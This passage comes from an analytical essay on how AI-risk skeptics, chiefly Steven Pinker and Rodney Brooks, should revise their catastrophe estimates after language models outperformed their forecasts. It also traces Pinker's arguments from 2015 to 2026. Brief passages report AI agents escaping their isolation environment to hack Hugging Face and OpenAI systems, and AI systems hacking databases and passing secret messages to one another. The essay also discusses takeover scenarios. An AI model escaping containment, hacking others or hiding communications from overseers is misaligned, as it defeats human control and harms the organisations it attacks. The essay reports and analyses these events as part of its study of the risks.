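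So the second defense can justify a partial offset much more easily than a complete one. A complete offset is also odd, because how soon human-level AI arrives and whether it will obey are different questions, and there is no reason to expect the evidence on them to balance exactly. If a skeptic's B fell by just enough to cancel the rise in A, either that was a coincidence or the skeptic chose B to keep the total the same.

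Still, people did learn things from the new systems that bear on B and C. Carlsmith recalls that he had not imagined talking to an intelligent machine and being understood, and had half expected to instruct one through very precise programming. Anyone who mainly feared a machine that would follow badly worded orders literally had some reason to lower B after using a language model. Carlsmith also notes that some feats, such as beating people at chess, turned out to be weaker evidence of machines' general powers than people had assumed. It is less clear that these lessons justify odds of nearly nine to one.

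Liam Robins's *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) shows how mixed such evidence can be. It revisits eleven claims, any of which would block an AI catastrophe if true, and compares his probabilities with those of a year earlier. Several alarming but limited incidents had made companies and officials pay attention, so Robins was more hopeful that people would notice a rogue AI and stop it. He raised the probability of this to 30%, which lowers C. But AI systems had also hacked into other organizations' databases and passed each other secret messages while admitting that such things were wrong, which reduced his hope that intelligence brings goodness. The chance of doom from his eleven claims rose slightly, from 37.5% to 42.2%.

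Robins's headline figure rose much more, from 3.38% to 17.42%, mainly because he no longer divided his result by more than ten to allow for general doubts. He is not a skeptic, and both of his totals are far above the skeptics'. But he shows his work, so a reader can see which factor fell, why it fell, and that its fall didn't cancel out the other factors.

### Where a failed prediction should do its damage

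The arithmetic so far takes B and C as given. Critics may answer that a psychologist or roboticist who was badly wrong about language models has shown poor judgment about machines, and that all his opinions on the subject should lose credit. The Duhem-Quine problem in the philosophy of science is relevant to this objection. The French physicist Pierre Duhem observed that a scientist never tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction follows from a group of assumptions, and when it fails, at least one of them is wrong, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* classes the problem as "holist" underdetermination, in which the evidence leaves open how to respond to a failure because nobody can test the hypotheses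 separately.

*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) recounts how the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used the same reasoning twice and was right only the first time. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity implied. In 1845 Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets, and a year later observers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what the theory predicted, so Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, and believed in it until he died. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit without an extra planet.

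Gershman, a Harvard psychologist, uses a result by the philosopher Michael Strevens (2001) to show how blame should divide. Let h be the central belief and a the side assumption, and suppose that the failed prediction followed from the two together and shows only that they are not both true. Then

P(h after the failure) = P(h) × (1 − P(a given h)) ÷ (1 − P(a given h) × P(h))

The new odds on the central belief equal the old odds multiplied by the chance that the side assumption was false if the central belief is true.

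Suppose a skeptic is 90% sure that predicting text can never produce general intelligence, and 50% sure that writing working computer code takes general intelligence. If both beliefs are true, language models won't write working code. Once the models do, the skeptic should still be 82% sure of the first belief, while confidence in the second should fall to about 9%. Gershman stresses that a strong prior belief can survive contrary evidence in this way through reasoning alone.

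He makes a similar point about Lord, Ross and Lepper's death penalty experiment. Jern and colleagues (2014) later showed that people whose views moved apart after reading the same studies might have been reasoning correctly, if they suspected that researchers slant their results. A skeptic who thinks AI companies exaggerate is likewise entitled to discount a company's demonstration, but has much less reason to do so after trying the product.

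The protection weakens quickly if the side assumption was well supported. If the skeptic had been 90% sure that coding takes general intelligence, the same failure would cut confidence in the central belief from 90% to 47%, or from 50% to 9% if the skeptic had started less sure of it. Skeptics who insisted in print that some task was far beyond pattern-matching can't later treat that claim as a passing remark.

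Repeated failures also add up. Language models wrote code, then passed professional exams, then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and AI has since produced major results in research mathematics. Suppose the skeptic had thought each of these tasks, separately, 50% likely to need general intelligence. Each success then halves the odds on the central belief, so confidence in it falls from 90% to 82%, 69%, 53% and finally 36%. Each of the four excuses was reasonable when the skeptic made it, but a person who makes all four and remains 90% sure has not accounted for the combined evidence.

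Even these figures are too favorable to the skeptic. Strevens's formula assumes that anyone who kept the central belief but dropped the side assumption would have fully expected the models to succeed. Such a person would probably still have been surprised. If they had given the models only an even chance of writing code, the first failed prediction alone would lower their confidence in the central belief to 69%.

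New side assumptions must also be plausible themselves. Gershman's example of a failure is the conspiracy theory, which supports each doubtful claim with another. The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists shield a theory's core with a "protective belt" of lesser hypotheses, but he expected changes to that belt to yield new predictions, some of which come true. For example, astronomers defended Newton's theory by proposing that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and they then found Neptune. If a skeptic says that models can code only because the internet is full of code, others can test that claim by giving the models problems in rarely used programming languages.

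Gershman argues only that stubbornness alone doesn't prove irrationality, not that people really reason this well. Mandelbaum, a philosopher, reads the evidence on belief change the other way. He thinks people respond to new information less by weighing it as a statistician would than by protecting their sense of who they are with a "psychological immune system." If he is right about most people, the formula describes how a skeptic could have reasoned but is little evidence of how any of them did.

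The Duhem-Quine problem is of limited help to the skeptics for another reason. In the example, it defends a theory about intelligence. The low catastrophe estimate was not among the assumptions that produced the forecast about computer code, so it needs defending from that forecast's failure only where it depended on the theory of intelligence.

### When one premise leans on another

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's stages gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages, and people find conditional probabilities hard to judge. Carlsmith warns that it is difficult to imagine fully that the earlier stages have come true, so people tend to estimate the later ones as if the world were still as it is today. Yudkowsky calls the resulting underestimates the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith adds that combining several stages into one judgment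 doesn't solve the problem, because some outcomes do require many things to happen.

A skeptic's surviving premise is also in doubt if it rests on the same theory as the one that failed. For example, a skeptic might hold that intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, each suited to its own task. This theory suggests that success with text won't spread to everything else, so human-level AI is far off. It also suggests that a machine good at its tasks will have no general ability or inclination to scheme for power. If AI then turns out to be far more general than the theory allowed, the skeptic should trust the theory less about both timelines and power-seeking.

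The invented example can include this. Suppose the skeptic's 0.1 for B came from being 90% confident in the theory. If the theory is right, B is 0.05. If it is wrong, B is 0.55. The average is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1

Now the surprise cuts confidence in the theory to 50%, and B becomes

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.3

With A at 0.8, B at 0.3 and C at 0.1, the estimate is 2.4%, three times the 0.8% reached by the skeptic who changed only A. Bringing it back to 0.1% would still mean lowering B to 0.0125. Starting from 0.3, that takes evidence about 34 times as likely if AI is controllable as if it isn't, compared with 8.8 times for the skeptic who changed only A.

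The skeptic had made a mistake before any language model appeared. B concerns only futures in which human-level AI arrives within the horizon, and in those futures the theory has already done badly. If the skeptic would have only 50% confidence in the theory in those futures, B should have been 0.3 from the start, and the first estimate should have been 0.3%. The surprise would then have multiplied that estimate by eight, to 2.4%, with no change in B. So the dependence between premises sometimes means that the old estimate was too low on the skeptic's own assumptions, rather than that a second revision is needed.

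C can depend on A for a more practical reason. Carlsmith expects that if AI improves gradually, people will meet smaller failures first and respond with recalls, laws and treaties, much as nuclear accidents made countries wary of nuclear power. Faster progress leaves less time for this. Pinker's 2015 argument for human control, for example, relied partly on slow progress. If having less time doubles C in the example to 0.2, and B is 0.3, the estimate becomes 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 4.8%.

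Some premises do not depend on others in this way. Keynes's point that killer robots would run out of battery holds under any theory of intelligence, and remote islands would be as remote if AI arrived in 2035 as in 2095. A skeptic whose estimate rests mainly on facts like these can give up the timeline premise and keep B and C nearly unchanged. A skeptic who relied on a general picture of what machines are like has to ask how much of that picture still holds, and with an estimate of 4.8% he could no longer call catastrophe very unlikely.

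## Steven Pinker's reasons from 2015 to 2026

Pinker relies on a general picture of what machines are like, and he has published it often enough that readers can follow it over eleven years. His reasons have changed more in that time than his conclusion, which has hardly changed. In 2015 he thought fears of runaway computers were "a waste of emotional energy", and in September 2026 he still called most doomsday scenarios preposterous.

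### 2015: a long time to plan

In 2015 the online magazine Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. Pinker's reply, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, starts from the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of information processing. If that is right, a machine could in principle match or exceed the human mind. Pinker doubted that anyone would build one, because nobody would have the "sustained technological and economic motivation". He argued that a company could build a machine to drive or to predict epidemics without copying a person, just as inventors built the car without copying the horse.

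He then gave the timeline, control and no-drive premises. On timing, he wrote that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away, just as it always has been", so people had a long time to plan. He was joking about a date that keeps receding, though taken literally the range means 2030 to 2040, which is earlier than many experts expect even now. He added that many recent advances had "shallow roots". He admitted that experts had sometimes laughed at technologies that arrived soon afterwards, but pointed out that other experts had promised nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities that nobody built.

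Pinker found it bizarre to think that roboticists would not build in safeguards, since people had already had the common sense to do so for table saws and space heaters. He then considered the objection that an AI might pursue one of its goals, such as getting energy, so cleverly that it overrode another, such as keeping people safe. He answered that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions. Progress was "hype-defyingly slow", he wrote, so there would be "plenty of time for feedback", with people making the adjustments at every stage. He gave no other answer to this objection, so it still stands if progress is fast.

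Pinker's argument depends more on progress being gradual than on human-level AI being distant. Engineers would get some feedback if human-level AI arrived in ten years through many versions, each in public use for a year or two, but none if it arrived in sixty years in one leap. Language models did come in versions, and millions of users found their faults, so part of the argument survived. But GPT-4 came only four years after GPT-2, and people had much longer to make cars and table saws safer.

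He also compared the danger to the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that did little harm when the year 2000 arrived. The comparison fits his control premise well, because programmers prevented much of the harm by fixing the fault beforehand. But they knew exactly what the fault was and when it would cause errors.

The no-drive premise addressed a different worry, that a machine might deliberately disable its safeguards. Pinker asked why it would want to. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In people, the wish to dominate comes from natural selection. He thought it telling that few prophets of doom imagined AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocent people or rule over everyone. The argument does not depend on how soon AI arrives.

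Pinker also considered misuse, arguing that a person who wanted to commit mass murder with robots would have to be technically brilliant and have a team of loyal, competent and perfectly secretive helpers. The plot would also have to avoid detection, betrayal, blunders and bad luck. Each requirement makes success less likely, and Pinker concluded that people had more pressing things to worry about.

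### 2018 and 2019: intelligence as a set of gadgets

Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* added a fuller theory of intelligence, and Popular Science published an adapted extract as *We're told to fear robots*. In it he calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", by which he means software modules that each know how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. Recognizing a face takes different knowledge from charming a mate, and any thinker must get its knowledge from the world one domain at a time. On this theory, it makes no sense to ask when AI will exceed human-level intelligence, and the concept of AGI is "barely coherent". He compares the fear that superhuman AI would enslave people to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize cattle.

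The theory fitted the AI of 2018 fairly well. One captioning program labeled a photograph of an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac, and a slight change to the scoring rules could make a program fail at a game it had mastered. Pinker called each system an "idiot savant" that could do little with problems it wasn't set up to solve. He wrote that the programs would surely get better, but he saw no sign of "foom", a nickname for runaway self-improvement.

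He also wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build AGI, partly because it would be commercially dubious. He was wrong, since DeepMind and OpenAI were both trying to build it at the time. The error matters because his 2015 essay had also relied on nobody having a sufficient motive.

Pinker turned the control premise into an argument that the usual disaster stories are self-refuting. In those stories, an AI asked for paper clips or happiness follows the instruction so literally that it destroys the people who gave it. Pinker objected that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would not be so stupid as to give it control of the universe without testing it. He also objected that a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains would not make elementary blunders about what people meant, because understanding a speaker's intent is part of intelligence. The objection about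 blunders has held up well, since modern language models correctly interpret "kill the light" as a request to turn it off. However, a machine can understand what people want and still do something else. The objection about testing is a prediction about how engineers and executives will behave, so no theory of intelligence can support it.

To support the resilience premise, Pinker borrowed an argument from the computer scientist Ramez Naam. A superintelligent program that designs a faster chip still needs someone to manufacture the chip in factories that use huge amounts of energy and materials from all over the world. Pinker wrote that without human cooperation, such a program would be "an impotent brain in a vat".

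The following year he repeated most of this for an anthology about Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he wrote that AI was "nowhere near achieving general intelligence". He wrote that systems worked only where they had gigantic training sets, an immediate and precise measure of success and an unchanging environment, and where the task needed no stepwise or abstract reasoning. This list is more exact than anything he had written in 2015. Language models have since succeeded without meeting most of these conditions. They write essays and business plans, for which no precise measure of success exists, and they work through long problems in steps.

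Pinker added evidence for the control premise in this essay. He pointed out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents had fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers had studied accident statistics and responded with many rules and design changes. He complained that people who fear AI write as if none of this had happened, and as if engineers would suddenly give untested machines control of the physical world.

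The safety record is impressive, and arguing from it doesn't require AI in particular to be slow. The argument does require time, because the improvement took most of a century and began after a great many deaths. The switch that cuts the power before someone is electrocuted in a bathroom dates from the 1960s, decades after homes had electricity. A society can learn this way only from accidents it survives, so the record is better evidence about ordinary AI accidents than about a disaster nobody could recover from.

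### 2022: the exchange with Scott Aaronson

Pinker first wrote at length about language models two years after GPT-3's release, in an exchange of essays with Scott Aaronson published on Aaronson's blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). They discussed whether ever larger versions of GPT-3 could do all the intellectual work that people do.

Pinker treated what larger models will be able to do as a separate question from whether people think the way GPT-3 does. He had strong evidence that people don't think that way. GPT-3 learned from half a trillion words, the equivalent of about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. But he accepted that a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently, as airplanes do. So the comparison with children is little help in predicting the abilities of larger models.

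On the engineering question, Pinker thought "general intelligence" was meaningless. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and inferred that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He concluded that there would be no superintelligence, AGI, foom or existential threat, "just better and better gadgets". But a collection of gadgets that is better than people at every economically and militarily important task would raise the same worries, whether or not anyone calls it general. Because Pinker listed "existential threat" among the things his theory ruled out, his confidence about safety also depended partly on the theory that had led him to expect narrow machines.

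In the same essay he admitted, in parentheses, that large neural networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. In that sentence he warned readers not to mistake such surprises for "a path toward omniscience and omnipotence". Human-level AI requires neither, so his warning did not rule out that the surprises were a path toward AI that was less than omniscient but still dangerous.

Aaronson replied that he had no definition of superintelligence but could describe something that would plainly count. He imagined a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. If thinking is computation, as Pinker believes, a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron and run the simulation faster. Whether anyone can build such a program is then an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

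Pinker answered that current AI was not heading toward a simulated, faster Einstein. Einstein visualized physical scenes and manipulated equations, he said, while a neural network would train on billions of physics problems and "soak up the statistical patterns". He added that Einstein was far from brilliant about everything, citing his proposal for a world government to keep humanity from destroying itself. Pinker also argued that speed would help less than Aaronson supposed, because there are so many possible theories that even a search a thousand times faster would cover few of them, and because faster thinking doesn't speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials. Aaronson objected that Pinker had changed the example, since the simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for guessing which theories to try, in addition to the speed.

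Aaronson's argument about search is stronger than Pinker's, but Pinker's point about experiments is sound and doesn't depend on his theory of gadgets. That point applies more to drugs, which need trials, than to mathematics, where proofs need no laboratory and AI has since had some of its most striking successes.

A month later the two returned to the subject in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022). The writer Sarah Constantin had pointed out that Pinker defends *g*, the general factor psychologists infer from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. If people differ in general intelligence, why couldn't a machine have more of it than any person? Pinker replied that *g* is a statistical summary of differences among people, like a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better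 sound systems, but nobody can learn how engines work from the rating or design a "supervehicle" by extending it.

Pinker also clarified what he meant by calling superintelligence incoherent. He said that anyone can define it and would recognize it on sight, as they would Superman, but that it isn't physically realizable and "we almost certainly will never" meet it. Aaronson thought this a big departure, since he had understood Pinker to be saying that nobody could even recognize such a thing. He asked whether Pinker was predicting that machines would not surpass people at everything important for thousands of years, or that they might do so this century but without danger, because they would still be only tools. The first answer would be a timeline premise. The second would be a no-drive or control premise, and anyone who gives it has to defend it for machines that really are better than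 people.

Like Pinker, Aaronson had underestimated deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In a comment that New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) reprinted, he said he had "utterly failed to predict" its success. He had thought the idea that human-level AI would emerge once computers were fast enough was one of the stupidest theses he had ever heard. He responded by taking a year away from quantum computing to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Pinker, by contrast, had a theory that implied the surprise didn't matter much.

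### 2023: ChatGPT and common sense

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For 25 years Pinker had opened his introductory psychology course by showing students that the best AI still lacked common sense, and he was "terrified" that ChatGPT would make that part of the lecture obsolete. He asked it whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. Its answer was that nobody had specified this. Pinker told the story in a February 2023 interview, Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* He concluded that the program did not grasp that people live for continuous stretches of time, because no text it was trained on made that explicit.

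He also said that, like most people, he would not have guessed that a system built on statistical patterns could write the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump. This was the second time in eight months that he had publicly admitted being surprised. He still thought the concept of AGI was as incoherent as the concept of a "general machine", and expected that people would "probably always" have devices that beat humans at some challenges and not at others.

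Between them, the 2022 exchange and the 2023 interview contain most of the claims about language models on which he can be checked.

| Date | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | He doubts that each larger GPT will avoid the blunders of the one before | Wrong about the best-known examples, which GPT-4 solved |
| June 2022 | Nobody uses GPT-3 for email, articles or legal briefs, because it cannot represent intentions | Soon out of date; by February 2023 he suggested that language models could draft wills and divorce agreements |
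| June 2022 | Current AI is not on a path to thinking as Einstein did | Unsettled as a claim about method, but AI now solves major open problems in mathematics |
| February 2023 | Language models will improve, but he doubts they will do so exponentially | They improved faster than he seems to have expected; "exponentially" depends on the measure |
| February 2023 | Blunders will become rarer but never disappear | Right so far |
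| February 2023 | Nobody can trace a model's "fact" to its source | Still largely true of what a model has memorized, though chatbots that search the web can cite pages |
| February 2023 | Machines will retrieve and digest large amounts of information better than people | Right |

Pinker's record is mixed. He was most accurate when he described faults that the models would keep, and least accurate when he inferred from a fault what they would be unable to do. He thought that a program without an explicit model of the world, or a way to represent intentions, would stay bad at common sense and useless for real correspondence. He based that inference on his theory of the mind, so the misses are evidence against the theory and not only bad luck in forecasting.

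Pinker also made a control argument in the interview, about disinformation and cheating. He said that people who fear new technology imagine the worst and forget countermeasures such as readers' skepticism, honor codes and watermarks. These are responses by society rather than safety features built into the machine, and they might work well enough against fake essays but would do little about a system that acts on its own.

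In March 2023 the writer Richard Hanania published an email discussion with Pinker. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* (2023), Hanania suggests that people who had defended IQ research against poor objections were now too ready to see intelligence as a single scale for all species and machines. Pinker again asked why an AI would have the goal of killing everyone. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted one of his harshest paragraphs, in which he complained that people who fear AI stack dubious assumptions until their argument "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain".

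Multiplying doubts in this way is right for a single scenario, as Pinker had done in 2015 with the lone mass murderer. It works much less well against the general claim that AI might cause a catastrophe, because many scenarios could make that claim true and their probabilities add up.

The paragraph is also evidence that Pinker dislikes the people he criticizes. He wrote that people who worry about AI share a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, and called it an occupational hazard of a community that prides itself on "raw brainpower". A critic could cite this dislike as his motive, but he had published his main arguments eight years earlier, so it cannot have led him to adopt them in response to language models.

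### Autumn 2026: the exchange with Scott Alexander

On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, saying that Pinker had done enough calling people "paranoid and preposterous". Six days later, Pinker declined in his open letter. He wrote that such debates reward clever insults and reduce a complex issue to two sides. He thought betting was a good idea, but on verifiable predictions, not on who wins over an audience. He apologized for any offense and said he was criticizing a set of ideas, not Alexander.

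In the letter, Pinker returned to his old argument that his opponents treat intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He repeated that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can know only what it has learned by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied in his own open letter that his argument does not require so strong a claim. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that a model will eventually surpass humans. He accepted that progress will level off at some point, but saw no reason for it to do so just below human level. He also accepted that AI is "spiky", meaning much better at some tasks than at others, but argued that if every skill keeps improving, even the weakest will in time exceed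 the human level.

He backed this with evidence that abilities rise together. Psychologists have found something like *g* in rats, primates and birds. Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which found that a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in language models' test scores, from grammar to software engineering. Models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in those skills.

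Pinker's 2022 answer about *g* also applies here, since a common factor summarizes test scores without identifying the mechanism behind them. But the summary may be enough to judge danger. If more computation improves nearly every skill at once, an observer can expect the next model to be better at hacking and biology as well as at sonnets, without knowing why. The gadget theory suggests that skills should improve separately, as engineers build each gadget, but language models have not developed that way.

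Alexander illustrated the point with a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues that pretended to prove machines can never be larger than people. It argued that "bigger" is meaningless because a tall, thin person and a short, fat one are each bigger in some respect, but a cruise ship is still bigger than both. The spoof refutes the claim that nothing can be more intelligent than a human because "intelligent" is vague, but it doesn't address Pinker's other claim, that intelligence has to wait for experiments.

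Alexander also accused Pinker of finding it implausible "at each GPT level", in 2019, 2022 and 2023, that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. The charge is partly right, since in 2022 Pinker did doubt that larger models would stop making the blunders of smaller ones. But in 2018 he had written that the programs would surely get better, and in 2022 he expected better and better gadgets. Alexander also quotes Pinker's 2023 remark "I doubt it will improve exponentially" but omits the next words, "but it will improve". Pinker expected progress every time but underestimated its speed and breadth. This error is milder than the one Alexander describes, but it weakens Pinker's argument for control more, because that argument depended on the pace of progress.

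On November 23 Pinker published a much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, without a date. He then notes that 2027, six weeks away, was the year the scenario's authors thought most likely. But in the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030, so the arrival of 2027 cannot refute it. Opening with this scenario also favors his chain-of-assumptions argument, because one detailed story is much less likely than the general outcome it illustrates.

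Four days later he appeared on Michael Shermer's podcast. The description of Shermer's *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026) lists three questions: whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where precise estimates of extinction come from. A similar description of Pinker's 2015 essay would probably have begun with how far off human-level AI was.

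### What he conceded

In the open letter, Pinker conceded that he had underestimated language models, as he had already admitted in 2022 and 2023, and that he had not foreseen how recklessly AI companies would release their products. The second concession is more important because it concerns human behavior rather than the technology. ITHome reported the concessions based on an account in the technology publication The Decoder.

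In 2015 Pinker thought it bizarre to suppose that builders would neglect safety, and in 2018 he thought nobody would be foolish enough to hand over control without testing. He can consistently keep a weaker version of the premise, since releasing a faulty chatbot too early is not the same as giving a machine control of the universe. But his confidence rested on the ordinary good sense of the people who build these systems, and he now thinks less of how some of them behave. ITHome adds that many of those driving the race come from the circles that had warned of the danger. This may embarrass Pinker's opponents, but it also weakens the control premise further, since even people who feared the technology did not hold back.

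Events in 2026 gave evidence both for and against Pinker's reasons. In July a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own to complete tasks, escaped from the environment meant to isolate them and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it, as Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. In 2018 and 2019 Pinker had taken comfort that no program had made a move toward taking over the lab. He could say that this still holds, because the agents were trying to complete a task and showed no sign of seeking power over anyone. But the incident fits badly with his picture of humans with a screwdriver at every stage. In September OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns, which is the caution Pinker had predicted.

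His premise about control has also changed from a forecast to a recommendation. In 2015 he expected safeguards to appear because engineers have common sense. In 2026, by ITHome's account, he calls for careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. This is good advice, and it follows naturally from what he wrote about regulation in 2019. But it lowers the probability of catastrophe only to the extent that companies and governments follow it, and the concession about recklessness gives reason to doubt that all of them will.

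Pinker has also changed his view of misuse. In 2018 he mocked the idea that teenagers would make a genocidal virus in their bedrooms, and in 2019 he listed homemade bioweapons among "supposed existential threats". He now counts bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents among the risks he takes seriously, though he may still think that none of them could end humanity. But in 2015 he argued that a murderer would need rare technical brilliance and a large team of trustworthy helpers, and a capable AI could supply some of the brilliance and replace some of the helpers. So by underestimating language models he also underestimated misuse, even if he was right all along about the goals machines would have.

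These concessions barely affect the no-drive premise. Pinker's argument for it has been the same since 2015 and depends on the difference between being able to do something and wanting to do it, not on any forecast. The concessions weaken his 2015 defense of the control premise, which relied on slow progress and sensible builders. He has since conceded a good deal on both, so defending human control now requires another reason to expect that people will have enough time and use it well.

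| Year | Timeline | Control | No-drive | Resilience and other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "15-to-25 years away", as always; too little economic motive to build it | Builders add safeguards, and slow progress leaves time for feedback | Goals are separate from intelligence; the wish to dominate comes from evolution | A mass murderer would need brilliance, loyal helpers and luck |
| 2018 | AGI is "barely coherent"; no sign of runaway improvement | Engineers test technology before use and keep adjusting it | Same argument | An AI needs human cooperation to get chips and energy |
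| 2019 | AI is "nowhere near" general intelligence | A culture of safety has cut accident deaths by more than 95% | Same argument | Same argument |
| 2022 | Larger models bring better gadgets, not superintelligence; he admits that his intuitions failed | Each hazard needs its own policies and patches | A tool will not develop a lust for domination | Science has to wait for experiments |
| 2023 | Models will improve, but probably not exponentially | Skeptical readers, honor codes and watermarks will limit misuse | Why would an AI have the goal of killing everyone? | Doomsday stories need too many assumptions |
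| 2026 | He concedes that he underestimated language models | He calls for independent oversight, accountability and human control, and concedes that companies were more reckless than he expected | Doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate | Any intelligence is good at only some problems and must learn from observation |

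## The reasons given by Brooks, LeCun, Mitchell and Marcus

Pinker argued that humans would keep control because progress was slow, then conceded that it had been faster than he expected. Brooks, by contrast, still gives the reason he gave in 2014, that machines with minds like ours are a very long way off. LeCun has argued since 2019 that machines will have no urge to dominate, an argument that never depended on what language models could do. Mitchell stressed the distance to human-level AI and later also the resilience of human society. Marcus published an estimate of the probability of catastrophe and later raised it.

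### Rodney Brooks

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Brooks called it a mistake to worry that anyone would develop malevolent AI in "the next few hundred years". He thought that with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentions of a lizard within thirty years. He argued that a malevolent machine could succeed only if it understood the world directly, had hands or tools that could outdo human ones, and knew people well enough to outwit them. He thought each would require inventions harder than landing a winged aircraft on a tree branch, which engineers had only just managed after a century of flight.

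Brooks also wrote that deep learning gives a machine no intent and no wants. In LeCun and Pinker's version of the no-drive premise, a machine could be brilliant and still want nothing beyond the goals people gave it. Brooks instead treated wanting as one more ability that nobody knew how to build, so his version holds only until engineers learn to build machines with goals of their own. His example was the Roomba, which perhaps had more will of its own than any other robot at the time but could not tell a person from any other obstacle.

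Brooks cited a review that counts against his own timeline. In it, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. They found that experts' predictions did not differ from other people's, and that predictions tended strongly to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, a range Pinker joked about the following year. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", and called the time scale a completely open question. But if no one knows, Brooks can't know that it will take centuries, and he should allow a real chance that it will take decades.

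Brooks answered the same 2015 Edge question as Pinker. In his reply, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) called fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded". He thought people were confusing performance with competence. A person who labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy also knows where to hold a bottle for the baby and how to pick the baby up. A program that produced the same label had none of this knowledge, and could have given that label to a grotesque collage of baby parts. He acknowledged that such programs were performing much better than specialists would have predicted five years earlier.

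Brooks returned to the point in 2017, in a blog post that became MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. He wrote that programs able to label a picture of people playing Frisbee had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee or whether a three-month-old can play. He was describing the programs of 2017, and he was right about them. He used this gap to show how far machines had to go, but it closed within about six years, and language models now answer such questions easily.

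In the same essay, Brooks gave a second reason for calm. He accused pessimists of imagining a superintelligence arriving in a world otherwise identical to today's. He expected somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines long before any evil superintelligence, and merely annoying ones before those. People would adjust the machines and their surroundings along the way, and any problems would not be sudden. This is a control premise, and Brooks published it before GPT-2. It could hold whether human-level AI comes in 2040 or 2300, as long as each generation of machines lasts long enough for people to learn from it. Pinker's argument depended on the same condition.

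#### Dates and grades

On January 1, 2018, Brooks gave dates for dozens of technologies and promised to grade himself every year until 2050, when he would be 95. He guessed that the field was less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, and admitted that he had made the figure up. That November he called the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machines by 2029 "Nonsense". He thought they might arrive by 2200, according to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018). Six months later, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks wished he had said 2300, the year he was by then using in his talks. He had given the 2200 date for Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence*, in which the 18 people who gave dates answered 2099 on average.

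In 2019 Brooks argued that human-level AI can't arrive before cars that can drive themselves anywhere, because a machine with human-level intelligence ought to be able to drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, had estimated that driverless cars were 30 to 50 years away, so Brooks concluded that human-level AI was at least that far off and probably much further. A commenter objected that Urmson had elsewhere predicted small deployments within five years, followed by 30 to 50 years of gradual spread. If so, the figure was about how long people take to replace their cars and is little help in predicting when a machine will be able to drive. Brooks insisted that Urmson meant fully capable cars.

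He wrote in the same post that if AGI is a long way off, nobody can say anything sensible today about its promises or threats. That supports a low estimate of the danger over the next few decades but no estimate for the longer run, which is much less reassuring than he had sounded in 2014.

By 2026 Brooks had graded many of his AI predictions from the 2018 list.

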